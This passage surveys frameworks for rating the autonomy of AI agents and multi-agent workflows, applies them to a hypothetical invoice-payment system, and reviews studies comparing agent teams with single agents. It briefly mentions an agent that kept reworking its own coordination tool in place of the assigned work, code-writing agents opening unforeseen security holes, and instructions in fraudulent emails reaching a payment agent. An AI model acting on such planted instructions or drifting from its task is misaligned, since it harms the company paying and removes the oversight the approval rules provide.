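| Multi-agent | `if llm_trigger(): execute_agent()` | The model starts another agent to look for duplicates |

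None of these lines mentions the user. A multi-step agent that needs the clerk's approval for every action is still a multi-step agent on this ladder, though Feng and colleagues would give it low autonomy. A router that sorts and pays invoices overnight hardly involves the clerk, but it is on the second-lowest step because a programmer wrote both paths.

An assessor can often place a system on this ladder by reading its code, without watching anyone use it. However, the code doesn't show how much harm a choice could do. A router that decides whether to release €1 million is at the same level as one that decides whether an email goes in the "invoices" folder.

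Hugging Face advises developers to use as little agentic behaviour as the job allows. Its example is a website for surfing trips. If customers want only to read about trips or contact the sales team, ordinary code can handle both requests reliably. But a customer who forgot their passport and may arrive a day or two late might ask whether they can still surf on Tuesday, with cancellation insurance. A multi-step agent could answer by checking the weather, travel distances and staff availability.

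The order of the steps is less natural than the table suggests, because the system gains one kind of control and loses another between the router and the tool call. Hugging Face's *AI Agents Are Here. What Now?* (2025), a blog post with a revised set of levels, describes which decisions the developer and the system make at each step. The system controls when each function runs if it is a router, but with a tool call it controls how a function runs and the developer controls when. Only the multi-step agent decides which functions to run, when and how.

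### Where the multi-agent step stands

Hugging Face's publications differ on whether multi-agent systems rank above multi-step agents. The smolagents guide gives multi-agent systems three stars out of three and multi-step agents two, the same as a tool call. *What is an Agent?*, from Hugging Face's course on agents, gives both three stars. The course lists the smolagents guide as the source of its table, so it may reproduce an earlier version.

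Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), also at Hugging Face, adapt the ladder again in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*. Their version is close to the blog post's. Both remove the multi-agent step and put an agent that writes and runs new code at the top.

| Step | smolagents manual | Agents course | Blog post | Mitchell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool call | 2 of 3 stars | 2 of 3 stars | 2 of 4 stars | Third of five levels |
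| Multi-step agent | 2 of 3 stars | 3 of 3 stars | 3 of 4 stars | Fourth of five levels |
| Multi-agent | 3 of 3 stars | 3 of 3 stars | Not a step | Not a step |
| Code-writing agent | 3 of 3 stars | Not listed | 4 of 4 stars | Fifth of five levels |

Mitchell and colleagues treat a multi-agent system as a combination of systems, each of which can be at any level. They list the number of agents separately from the levels, along with features such as adaptability and the range of tasks. InfoQ (2025) similarly describes the original smolagents launch as treating multi-step agents and multi-agent systems as two kinds of agent-based system, without ranking one above the other.

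The code also gives little reason to rank multi-agent systems higher. The line `if llm_trigger(): execute_agent()` is a yes-or-no choice, as in a router, except that one outcome starts an agent. If the model picks that agent from a list, the choice resembles a tool call. If a programmer's code always runs a reading agent and then a matching agent, the two agents share the work, but no model's output triggers either one. Such a system would be a multi-agent workflow but would not meet the manual's description of the multi-agent step.

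One argument for the higher rank is that starting another agent sets off a loop of further decisions, while an ordinary tool call runs a function that a programmer wrote. This lets the model do more, but how much more depends on what the second agent is allowed to do. An agent that can only search for duplicate invoices adds little.

### Agents that write their own code

Mitchell and colleagues put code-writing agents at the top level because a developer can no longer list everything the system might do. At the four lower levels, developers control the code that the agent can use, so they can block communication with outsiders, for example. An agent that writes and runs new code may open a security hole that developers did not foresee.

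The position of this step matters in practice because Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody should build fully autonomous agents. They examined how the risks and benefits for 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and safety, change as agents become more autonomous. For example, a model's error at the tool-call level may lead it to choose the wrong tool, and in a multi-step agent one error can cause others. Some values bring more benefits as well as more risks at higher levels, because an accurate agent can save more time if it can do more kinds of work. The researchers found no clear benefit from full autonomy and many foreseeable harms.

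Their evidence comes from earlier research, product descriptions, industry surveys, case studies and news articles. It supports a reasoned account of how more autonomy could lead to harm, but it doesn't include a comparison of failure rates between the levels. To make one, a researcher could give agents from several levels the same invoices and record wrong payments and data leaks.

The boundary of the top level is also unclear. In their text, Mitchell and colleagues define full autonomy as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints", but their table mentions only creating and running new code. InfoQ reports that smolagents supports secure agents that write their actions in code. An invoice agent that writes short programs in a restricted environment, with no access to the internet or the bank, would reach the top level according to the table but probably not according to the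 text. If fully autonomous agents were banned, whether the company could use this agent would depend on which definition the ban used.

### Profiles instead of a single ladder

In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade control (as autonomy) alongside efficacy, goal complexity and generality. An agent's profile gives a score from 0 to 5 for each property.

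Autonomy (A) here means the ability to act without outside direction or control. At A.3, a system does most tasks independently but relies on the person or organisation in charge for critical decisions. At A.4, it does everything alone in certain circumstances, and at A.5, it needs no oversight anywhere.

On the goal complexity (GC) scale, a GC.1 agent pursues a single goal directly, a GC.4 agent must order and balance many subgoals, and a GC.5 agent can also set its own goals. Generality (G) is the range of tasks the agent masters, which is one specialty at G.1, a group of closely related tasks at G.2, and every human cognitive task at G.5.

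Efficacy (E) is an agent's power to affect its surroundings, which depends on how much the agent can change and where it acts. In a simulated environment, such as a game, people can often reset the results. In a mediated environment, the agent affects the world only through people. In a physical environment, it acts on objects directly.

| Where the agent acts | Constrained impact | Intermediate impact | Comprehensive impact |
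|---|---|---|---|
| In a simulation | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| Through people | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Directly on physical objects | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |

An agent that can only observe gets E.0 in any environment. For other agents, the score is E = *i* + *e*. Impact *i* is 1, 2 or 3, from constrained to comprehensive, and environment *e* is 0, 1 or 2, from simulated to physical. A constrained agent in the physical world therefore gets the same score (1 + 2) as an intermediate one that acts through people (2 + 1). This assumes that a step in impact is worth as much as a step in environment. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call the table initial guidance and accept that its weightings may need to change.

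The table has no row for direct digital action, such as when an agent doing office work releases a bank transfer itself. That agent is not in a simulation, doesn't rely on a person to carry out its decision and doesn't handle physical objects. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's own example of an AI adviser that trades millions of dollars on its own doesn't fit any row either, though it clearly has more power than one that only recommends trades.

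They apply the four scales to some older systems: the Go-playing program AlphaGo, two language models and a self-driving Waymo car.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | A.3 | E.1 | GC.2 | G.1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | A.2 | E.2 | GC.3 | G.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | A.3 | E.3 | GC.4 | G.3 |
| Waymo car | A.4 | E.4 | GC.4 | G.2 |

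AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are both at autonomy level A.3 but have little else in common. AlphaGo chooses its moves without help, but it pursues one goal in one game, and a bad move can only lose that game. Claude can work on several objectives in different fields and affect the world through other software. A company that knew only their autonomy level might supervise them the same way, although a mistake by Claude could delete a customer's records.

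Even their shared level is debatable. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate AlphaGo A.3 because people start and end its games and handle technical problems. But AlphaGo makes its critical decisions, which are its moves, without human input. Another assessor could reasonably rate it A.4 because it does everything alone in one particular circumstance, a game of Go.

An agent's profile can also change when its model doesn't. Giving a chatbot access to a company's accounting system may immediately raise its efficacy, and adding memory may let it pursue more complex goals. An invoice agent's profile therefore describes a particular combination of model, tools and workplace, and the agent may need a new assessment when any of these changes.

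Scores on four properties don't always produce a ranking. Claude scores at least as high as AlphaGo on every property, so it ranks above AlphaGo however an assessor weights them. The Waymo car has more autonomy and efficacy than Claude but less generality, and the two are equal on goal complexity. To rank them, the assessor would have to decide how to weigh generality against autonomy and efficacy, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give no rule for doing so.

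## How multi-agent workflows are built, and which level they get

A developer who wants several agents to process invoices could have them work in a fixed order, take instructions from an orchestrator or discuss each invoice in a shared chat. Microsoft's *Agent Framework's Orchestration Patterns Reach 1.0* (2026) announced finished software for five such designs. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) also describes five, which only partly overlap with Microsoft's. Most of these designs are versions of a fixed pipeline, a router, an orchestrator with workers, peers that exchange messages, or independent agents whose answers are merged.

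### The main designs

In a fixed pipeline, which Microsoft calls sequential orchestration, code runs the agents in a set order. The reading agent turns the invoice into a record of the supplier, amount and order number. The matching agent receives that record, adds the order it found and passes both on. The run ends when the last agent finishes. If the reading agent drops a digit from the amount, every later agent works with the wrong amount. The developer knows the steps in advance, so a person can check the work between any two of them. Microsoft suggests scripted designs like this for approval chains and other work that needs a strict order and an audit trail.

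A router adds a decision by having a model read each incoming document and pick the agent to handle it, perhaps one for invoices and another for credit notes. The run ends when that agent finishes. A person can review the router's choices or take the documents it can't assign. Mistakes are easy to miss because, as Anthropic warns, if a router misclassifies or drops something, the system does nothing instead of crashing. In the related handoff design (Microsoft, 2025), the agents themselves can transfer control. An invoice agent that identifies its document as a credit note passes the job to the credit-note agent, and the run continues until an agent completes it.

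An orchestrator plans the job, sends each worker an instruction, and uses the result to decide what to do next. When it judges the job complete, it puts together the final result. The workers report only to the orchestrator. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the main agent writes code itself and sends workers to search large codebases. Each worker returns a summary, which keeps the main agent's history short but can leave out something another worker needs. If the fraud agent finds that a supplier has changed its name, the matching agent will get this information only if the orchestrator recognizes why it matters and passes it on. Anthropic reports that critical details often disappear after several such handoffs. A person can approve the orchestrator's plan, or the developer can mark certain tools as needing approval. In Microsoft's framework, the workflow then pauses for human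 review before it uses those tools.

*How Agents Manage Other Agents* (Schmid, 2026) orders four types of orchestrator by how closely they control their workers, starting with one that calls a worker like any other function. In Anthropic's "agent teams", by contrast, the workers stay active, take tasks from a shared queue and build up context on their part of the work. They can't easily share findings while they work, so two of them may make incompatible changes to the same file.

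Peer agents exchange messages without anyone planning the whole job. In the simplest case, one agent drafts and another checks, and they repeat this until the checker accepts the draft or they reach a maximum number of attempts. In a group chat, several agents read and add to one conversation. Microsoft's version has a manager that decides who responds next and when to ask a person, so the peers are not entirely equal. Agents can also read and write to a shared database with no coordinator. Each decides how to respond to what it finds there, and a person can read or correct the entries. Such a run may never end by itself, because the agents can keep responding to each other's findings and comments. Anthropic therefore advises developers to set a time limit, stop after several rounds with no new findings, or have one agent decide when the answer is good enough.

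Independent agents don't see each other's work. Code gives them the same task, or separate parts of one, and a program or another agent merges the answers. Anthropic includes both splitting a task and voting on it in this design. For example, three agents might check the same invoice for fraud, and code could hold the payment if two of them object. The run ends when the last answer arrives or a deadline passes. A person fits most naturally at the merge, perhaps to settle a split vote.

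Developers often combine these designs. For example, an orchestrator may run the whole job while a few of its workers share a database. For most purposes, Anthropic recommends starting with an orchestrator and workers.

### One invoice system in full

Suppose a company has an orchestrator and four worker agents that read invoices, match them to orders, check for fraud and make payments. The accounts manager gives the orchestrator the standing goal of paying every valid invoice by its due date.

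A pump supplier emails an invoice for €14,500. The orchestrator, which runs on a language model, sends the attachment to the reading agent and gets back the supplier, amount, bank details and order number. It gives these to the matching agent, which finds that the order covers only €12,000. The orchestrator then has the matching agent look for a second order, where a fixed pipeline might have stopped, and the agent finds one for €2,500. The fraud agent compares the bank details with earlier invoices and reports no problem. The payment agent then prepares a transfer. Because the amount is above €10,000, code in the payment tool pauses the run and shows the manager the invoice, both orders and the fraud report. The manager approves, the transfer goes through, and the orchestrator marks the invoice as paid.

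An invoice for €800 goes through the same process without the pause, so nobody sees it before the company pays. If the fraud agent objects to an invoice, the orchestrator rejects it and records the reason in a log. The manager can read the log and switch the system off but can't edit the agents' work. The transfers are instant, and the company can't recall them.

### Its level on each scale

The system is at level 3 on OpenAI's scale, well short of level 5. It qualifies for level 3 because the document that Axios quotes defines agents as "systems that can take actions", and a payment is an action. The other reported wording, which PYMNTS repeats, requires an agent to act on a user's behalf for several days. The system works through a queue of invoices for months but spends minutes on each, so by that wording it qualifies only if the whole queue counts as one job.

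Feng and colleagues would probably place this workflow at level 4. They describe an approver as someone whose tasks include "signing off on consequential actions", and the €10,000 rule determines which payments need sign-off. At level 3, the system would also ask the manager for advice on its plans. For the €800 invoice, however, the manager has only a log and an off switch, like an observer at level 5. If 95 of every 100 invoices are below the limit, the manager is an observer for most of the work.

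Mirsky's scale is harder to apply. The system acts alone on well-defined sub-tasks, as at L2. It also returns control to a person, but L3 requires the system itself to decide when to do so, and here a programmer set the amount that triggers it. The system would therefore stop for a routine invoice of €11,000 but pay a confusing one of €9,000. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) places its own agents at L2 for a similar reason. They sent emails, ran commands and managed files by themselves, but couldn't reliably recognise when a task was beyond them.

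One could also argue for L4 by comparing the €10,000 limit to the fence around Mirsky's warehouse robot. But Mirsky presents the ability to hand back control as an addition to L2, which suggests that each level includes the abilities of the levels below it. If so, the system can't reach L4 without meeting the condition for L3.

Two Hugging Face sources rate the system differently. In the Hugging Face manual, a system is multi-agent when "one agentic workflow can start another agentic workflow". The orchestrator starts the matching agent, which runs its own loop of searches, so the system gets three stars out of three. Mitchell and colleagues' scale has no multi-agent level, and the orchestrator counts as a multi-step agent, the fourth of five levels, because it controls how the program continues but doesn't write and run new code.

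Zheng and colleagues at ExxonMobil give a system separate levels for capability (C1 to C5) and permission (A1 to A5). A C4 system can plan and complete open-ended work from a goal, as the orchestrator did when it looked for a second order. An assessor who saw the orchestrator handle only simple invoices might choose C3, because it would seem to follow a set route.

The approval rule puts large payments at A3, where a person supervises and an action needs approval, a way to reverse it or something else that limits the damage. The €800 payment has none of these, so small payments are at A4, where people set goals and limits beforehand and don't approve individual actions, even irreversible ones. If a system's level reflects the most freedom it has, this one is at A4 overall. *Designing Intelligent Enterprise Agents* divides the work at the same point, with large payments at its level L2 and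 small ones at L3.

| Scale | Level | Deciding feature | Strongest alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 3, Agents | It takes actions | Below 3, if each job must last days |
| Feng and colleagues | 4, Approver | The manager approves large payments | 5, for small payments alone |
| Mirsky | L2 | A fixed rule decides when to stop | L4, if the limit counts as a fence |
| Hugging Face manual | 3 of 3 stars | One agent starts others | 2 stars, if the workers count only as tools |
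| Mitchell and colleagues | Fourth of five | The orchestrator decides how to continue | Fifth, if an agent writes and runs new code |
| ExxonMobil, capability | C4 | It plans from a goal | C3, if it always follows the same route |
| ExxonMobil, permission | A4 | Nobody approves small payments | A3, if the company could cancel them |

### Why the levels differ

Lassiter and Bent explain that some scales measure autonomy by how the agent performs tasks, some by the agent's role and others by the user's role. The invoice system can therefore be near the top of one scale and in the lower half of another without either rating being wrong. Changing the system one feature at a time can show which features affect its rating on each scale.

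| Version | OpenAI | Feng | Mirsky | Hugging Face manual | ExxonMobil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 3 | 4 | L2 | 3 stars | C4, A4 |
| One agent has all the tools | 3 | 4 | L2 | 2 stars | C4, A4 |
| Code fixes the order of the agents | 3 | 4 | L2 | 2 stars | C3, A3 at most |
| The manager approves every payment | 3 | 4 | L2 | 3 stars | C4, A3 |

Replacing the five agents with one changes only the Hugging Face rating. The new agent can read, match, check and pay as before, and the manager has the same role. The number of agents depends on how a developer divided the software, and two developers could divide the same job differently.

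If code fixes the order, no agent starts another, so the system loses its third star. Its capability falls to C3, and because ExxonMobil's framework limits C3 systems to A3, the company would have to add approvals or a way to cancel small payments. This is strange because the fixed-order version is more predictable than the original but is allowed to do less on its own. Zheng and colleagues write that a less capable system may get more freedom within a tightly limited task, but their table of maximum levels doesn't include this exception.

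The biggest change for the manager is having to approve every payment, which means seeing all 100 invoices instead of five. The manager's role is still the same, so the workflow stays at level 4 on Feng and colleagues' scale. That scale depends more on the kind of involvement the user has than on how often it occurs.

Scope is also separate from the number of agents and their independence. If the company added payroll, purchasing and tax returns to the system's work, the system might need ten more agents, or only more tools for the existing ones. It would remain at OpenAI's level 3 until it did the work of a whole organisation, and at Feng and colleagues' level 4 if the manager still approved only the large payments. A workflow can thus have many agents with little independence and a narrow job, or a single agent that handles a broad job unsupervised.

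### Levels of the whole and of its parts

Zheng and colleagues rate one multi-agent system higher than the individual agents in it. ExxonMobil uses the system to find and repair gaps in drilling data. When someone asks it to "find and fix data gaps", a supervising agent sends the job to one agent that finds the gap, another that works out the cause from the logs, and a third that starts the repair. The individual agents are at C3 and usually reason in only three or four steps. Together they can break a goal into parts and carry it out, so Zheng and colleagues rate the system C4. They recommend rating the combined system, because some of its behaviour doesn't come from any single agent.

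A supervisor doesn't always have this effect. ExxonMobil's second system helps engineers in oil and gas fields and has specialist agents for six kinds of analysis, such as reading equipment drawings and calculating equipment sizes. Its supervisor sends each question to one specialist rather than building a plan that uses several, so ExxonMobil rates the whole system only C3. ExxonMobil rated its own systems, so these levels aren't independent evidence, but they show how the same kind of architecture can get different levels depending on what the supervisor does.

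On Feng and colleagues' scale, an agent can also have a higher level than the system it belongs to. The fraud agent's user is the orchestrator. If the fraud agent chooses its own checks and never consults the orchestrator, it is close to level 5, while the whole system is at level 4 because the manager approves large payments. The payment agent's user is also the orchestrator, not the manager, because the orchestrator asked it to pay. A record of each worker's level relative to its own user could therefore omit the manager's approval, which is the only decision a human makes in the workflow.

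The reading agent's level is also unclear, because the framework doesn't specify whether to assess the agent's part in the whole job or only its own task. The orchestrator decides when to call the agent and what to do with the result, which resembles an operator's role at level 1. But once the agent has an invoice, it reads the whole thing without help, which looks more like level 5.

*Balancing Autonomy and Alignment* (2023) rates separate aspects of a multi-agent system instead of giving the whole system one level. It rates HuggingGPT, an early system in which a central model assigned work to other models, at L2 (autonomous) for breaking down a goal and for choosing and combining models. In another system, three task-management agents communicate by a fixed protocol, but the role of one of them is adaptive (L1). The invoice system could get a high rating for planning and a low one for communication,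 since its workers can report only to the orchestrator.

Different tasks can also have different levels. *How much can you delegate to agents?* (Yoon, 2026), a guide from the software company PostHog, bases the level on whether the task is easy to check and undo, regardless of how good the model is.

| | Costly to undo | Cheap to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Hard to check | Level 0, the agent assists | Level 1, a person stays involved |
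| Easy to check | Level 2, the agent works but its last step needs a safety check | Level 3, the agent works alone |

Reading an invoice is at level 3 because the company can compare the result with the original and read it again. Rejecting an invoice as fraudulent may be at level 1, since fraud is hard to confirm but a wrong rejection is easy to withdraw. An instant payment is at level 2, even if it is only €800. The safety check doesn't have to be a person, and Yoon encourages developers to build such checks into the software to avoid delaying the work. The payment's level would change if the bank let the company recall payments, but a better model wouldn't change any of these levels.

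### One ladder or two axes for coding agents

Programmers who use several agents have a similar dispute over an eight-level ladder that software engineer Steve Yegge published with the launch of Gas Town, a program that coordinates coding agents. The ladder grades how a developer works, not the software directly. According to O'Reilly's *Steve Yegge Wants You to Stop Looking at Your Code*, the first four levels cover increasingly advanced use of AI in a code editor, and the last four cover coding agents. At level 5, the developer stops opening the editor. Waiting for one agent is boring, so the developer starts another, and soon six are running in parallel. At the top level, Yegge says in a talk published by IT Revolution, the developer has so many agents that they build an orchestrator to control them all. Yegge thinks 70% of engineers are stuck at levels 1 and 2, according to notes on a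 podcast interview, *From IDEs to AI Agents with Steve Yegge*.

Readers disagree about what the ladder measures. Adi (2026), in *The 8 Stages of AI Coding*, treats it as measuring how many agents someone runs and how they are connected, and explicitly separates this from trust. Potencier (2026), in *The 8 stages of AI engineering maturity*, calls it an "AI trust gradient". Both readings fit because a developer who climbs the ladder normally comes to trust one agent before adding more.

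In *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, Osmani (2026) argues that a developer's willingness to let a single agent work alone and skill at coordinating many agents need separate axes. Osmani calls the first axis agency, which is close to what Feng and colleagues call autonomy.

| Axis | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Suggests actions and waits for a decision | Does a limited task and keeps reporting back | Works towards a goal and tries different approaches |
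| Orchestration | One agent | Several agents that work separately | An orchestrator turns a queue into continuous work, and people handle the exceptions |

A developer who leaves one agent to look for a difficult bug overnight is high on agency and low on orchestration. A second developer, who runs six agents that ask before every edit, is low on agency and in the middle on orchestration. Yegge's ladder would probably place the second developer higher, even though the first gives an agent much more freedom. The invoice system is high on orchestration because it works through a queue and involves the manager mainly in large payments. Its workers are nearer the middle on agency because each does a limited task and reports back.

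In the same article, Osmani still uses a single ladder of six levels, with "parallel delegation" to many agents at level 4, just above an agent that pursues a goal by itself at level 3. Osmani defends this order as the path engineers tend to follow, and adds that they move between levels during a normal day. The order therefore describes common habits, and a team could still coordinate many agents before trusting any of them to pursue a goal by itself.

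The orchestration axis also combines two things, the number of agents and whether work arrives without a person starting it. A single agent that paid invoices from a queue all night would rank low on number of agents but high on starting work without a person. Osmani presents orchestration as a skill, but a developer's results also depend on the model. Willison (2026) quoted Yegge's account that Gas Town worked well with models up to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, then "fell apart at the seams" with Opus 4.7, which kept adjusting Gas Town instead of starting on real work. Yegge had reached the top of the ladder, although he had used Gas Town only to develop Gas Town itself.

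## Whether more agents means better work

Hugging Face's smolagents manual and Yegge's ladder both put the use of several agents at the top. A team sometimes does better work than one agent, but its place at the top doesn't guarantee that. A team also usually uses far more computation, and recent studies have tried to separate the effect of the extra agents from the effect of the extra computation.

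### Anthropic's research agents

In June 2025, Anthropic explained how it had built Claude's Research feature, which has an orchestrator and several subagents that search in parallel. The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent* reports that, in Anthropic's internal tests, a team with Claude Opus 4 in the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. Willison (2025), who had been sceptical, responded that he was now "sold on multi-agent LLM systems".

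The improvement was expensive. Providers charge by the token, the fragment of text that a model reads or writes. Anthropic's *How We Built Our Multi-Agent Research System* (2025) reports that a typical agent uses about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many. By those figures, a team uses nearly four times as many tokens as one agent, and a single agent might have found more if it had used that many. The multi-agent system beat a cheaper one at broad research, which splits easily into separate searches, but the test doesn't show how much of the gain came from splitting the work.

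### Four kinds of team against one agent

Kim and colleagues compared a single agent with four kinds of team: independent agents, an orchestrator with workers, peers that debate, and a hybrid in which an orchestrator's workers can also message each other. They tried to isolate the effect of the design by keeping the instructions, tools and computing budget the same. A team had the same limit on total steps as a single agent, so each member got fewer. They ran 260 combinations of design, model and benchmark, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic that newer models have since overtaken.

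The table shows the single agent's average success rate and how far above or below it two of the team designs scored, as a percentage of that rate.

| Benchmark | Task | Single agent | Independent agents | Orchestrator and workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Work of a junior financial analyst | 34.9% | +57% | +81% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information across websites | 31.8% | −35% | 0% |
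| Workbench | Common office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing reported software faults | 52.2% | −15% | −3% |
| Terminal-Bench | Jobs on a computer's command line | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| PlanCraft | Making objects in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% | −50% |

Peers did slightly better than the orchestrator on websites (+9%) and office tasks (+6%) but did badly at Minecraft (−42%). Across all benchmarks and designs, the average effect of using a team was −0.3%. That average poorly predicts the effect on any one job, because the effects range from −70% to +81%.

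The execution records suggest why the results differ so much. In the finance tasks, one agent could study regulatory news while another read company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations, and the orchestrator then combined their findings. A single agent had to do these searches one after another and ran out of steps before it got far with any. But to make a wall in Minecraft, an agent only has to look up the recipe, place six blocks and craft the wall. The team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third, although the recipe took one step to find and every agent could already see the inventory. Messages between the agents used up the budget.

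Preparing an invoice is more like making the wall, because one agent can't match an order number until another has read it. Checking 300 suppliers for duplicate accounts would be easier to divide among agents. Of the six benchmarks, Workbench is the closest to the invoice system. Teams did about as well as a single agent on it, except for teams of independent agents, which did worse.

Kim and colleagues also used a statistical model to estimate when adding agents helps. They found that it is unlikely to help if a single agent's success rate is above about 45%. This rule correctly predicted the effect of using a team in 94% of 16 further pairings of a model with a benchmark. If the rule held everywhere, teams would be unlikely to help in most real workflows, because a company probably wouldn't use an invoice agent that got more than half its invoices wrong.

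The 45% figure is less certain than that success suggests. It comes from dividing one coefficient in the model by another. The first, for the number of agents, is 0.040, but its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so the number of agents may have no effect by itself. The second describes how that effect changes as the single agent gets better, and Kim and colleagues no longer treat it as confirmed once they allow for having only six benchmarks. OpenAI's models were also an exception to the threshold on the finance tasks, averaging 46.5% alone, just above it, and 79% with an orchestrator. The journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), describes the threshold as "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle".

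### How errors spread

Kim and colleagues estimated how much extra work coordination failures caused in each design, compared with a single agent. The factor was 17.2 for independent agents, 7.8 for peers, 5.1 for the hybrid and 4.4 for an orchestrator with workers. The number of failed tasks rose much less, to about 1.1 to 1.3 times the single agent's. The single agent already failed at about half the tasks, so that number could at most have roughly doubled. The extra-work factor also had no clear effect on success once the statistical model accounted for efficiency and other properties of the designs.

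The order of the designs is still plausible. An orchestrator reads its workers' results before combining them, so it can catch mistakes. For the independent agents, a program simply joined the answers together without checking them. A program that took a vote might have done better, so the result is stronger evidence against this way of merging than against independent agents in general.

The designs also differed in the kinds of error they produced. A single agent overlooked something it had already established in 16% to 25% of cases, depending on the benchmark, compared with 8.3% for an orchestrator and its workers. Anthropic's warning that details get lost in handoffs evidently doesn't apply to every orchestrator. The hybrid design had the most coordination failures, such as agents misreading each other's messages or working on conflicting assignments, with a rate of 12.4% compared with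 1.8% for the orchestrator design. A hybrid team needed 44 turns on average for a job that took a single agent seven.

### The same budget for one agent

These experiments had an average budget of 4,800 tokens per task, which is very small for agents that can now do a day's programming. Other researchers have equalised resources in different ways. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) audited nine published studies and found that they often compared teams with a single answer from a single model. A stronger baseline has the same model answer the question several times and uses code to choose the most common answer. Like a team, this uses more computation than a single answer, but the copies never communicate.

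Teams beat a single answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these the team was no longer ahead once the single model could answer repeatedly. In eight of the nine studies, teams did worse on average than this kind of baseline or one with a similar budget. In a study by Choi and colleagues, which the audit includes, debate lowered a team's accuracy even though the team still beat a single answer. Five agents that debated were right 71.5% of the time, compared with an average of 67.0% for one answer, but a vote on the five agents' first answers, before they had read each other's, was right 74.7% of the time.

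Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, offer a mathematical reason to expect this. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything a single agent has read and worked out, and *M* the messages that a team would pass on from that material. Since *M* comes from *C*, it can't contain more information about the answer:

*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*)

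Here *I* is mutual information, which measures how much you can learn about one thing from another. An ideal single agent can therefore always do at least as well as the team, because it could write the same messages to itself and answer from them.

In the test, a single agent and teams of agents answered questions that require several linked facts, and each team shared a budget of reasoning tokens equal to the single agent's. The single agent was the best system, or not clearly worse than the best, at every budget except 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning. At 500 tokens, it averaged 39.0%, against 38.0% for a debate and 37.6% for agents working in sequence. The advantage is small, but the single agent also used fewer reasoning tokens than any of the teams.

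The proof assumes that the single agent uses all the information it is given. Real models overlook things in long or cluttered material, and Tran and Kiela expect teams to catch up with single agents when this problem is severe enough. The proof also assumes that one agent is allowed to see everything. A company might keep its payment agent away from incoming email so that instructions in a fraudulent message can't reach it. Tests of accuracy on harmless questions measure neither this benefit nor the time a team can save by working in parallel.

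*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) compares a team of agents with a single agent that takes each role in turn within one conversation. A single agent can do this because the members of most teams are the same model with different instructions. On DROP, a reading test, the small model GPT-4o mini scored 66.2 with a plain question, 81.1 when one agent worked through all the roles, and 83.1 when separate agents filled them. Most of the improvement therefore came from dividing the job into steps rather than from giving the steps to different agents.

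On HotpotQA, which asks about facts from several documents, the separate agents kept a larger lead, 72.1 to 68.4, but cost $1.44 instead of $0.53. With a second workflow that the researchers designed for a single agent, one agent equalled or slightly beat the team on all six main benchmarks. The single agent was cheaper mainly because a model can store its processing of the shared history and reuse it for each role. The researchers calculated the savings for GPT-4o mini by assuming that this storage works perfectly, so a real bill could be higher.

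Teams of agents do better when the aim is variety. *CuriousTogether* (2026) divides each system's score by the tokens it used. On this measure, a single agent scored highest on factual and common-sense questions, while teams scored highest at writing stories and reducing stereotypes. Several agents with different starting points may produce a wider range of ideas, which is valuable in a story but of little use for an invoice with one correct total.

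### Larger teams

Kim and colleagues tried teams of up to nine agents with two of Google's models. The weaker one, Gemini 2.0 Flash, did best with seven. The stronger one, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gained little from more than five agents under an orchestrator, and its peer teams peaked at a smaller size than Flash's. Communication is one reason for the limit. The total number of turns *T* grew faster than the number of agents *n*, roughly as

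*T* = 2.72 × (*n* + 0.5)^1.724

Doubling a team from three agents to six would raise the number of turns from about 24 to 69, and ten agents would need about 157. With a fixed budget, each turn would have to be shorter. The figures for six and ten agents are extrapolated from smaller teams, and a design that lets agents communicate less might avoid much of the increase.

Fred Brooks argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (November 2026), a study of agents that build web applications, finds that token use per agent falls as a team grows to about eight agents, then rises again. Total token use increases throughout. A team of about eight therefore uses the fewest tokens per agent, but it won't necessarily produce the best application or the lowest bill.

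Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* reports that in CooperBench, a test of programming agents, two agents that shared the work did worse than one agent that did all of it. Better models may not solve the problem. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) studied eight models in a setting where agents were told to cooperate and could help each other without any loss to themselves. Capability still didn't predict cooperation, although explicit rules for working together roughly doubled the performance of some models. Knowing the capability level of every agent in a workflow is therefore not enough to know how well they work together.

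### A chain of ten steps

Suppose an invoice passes through ten agents, each of which does its step correctly 95% of the time. If the errors are independent and any one of them spoils the result, only about 60% of invoices (0.95¹⁰) will be processed correctly.

If a checker after each step finds and repairs half the errors, the error rate per step falls from 5% to 2.5%, and the chain succeeds 0.975¹⁰ of the time, or about 78%. This is a strong argument for adding agents, but the 78% figure depends on the checker never damaging correct work. If it also spoils 1% of the correct results, success falls to 70%. If it spoils 3%, the chain does slightly worse than without a checker.

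| After each step | Correct per step | Chain succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| No checker | 95% | 60% |
| The checker repairs half the errors | 97.5% | 78% |
| It also spoils 1% of correct results | 96.6% | 70% |
| It spoils 3% of correct results | 94.7% | 58% |
| It repairs only a tenth of the errors, but spoils nothing | 95.5% | 63% |

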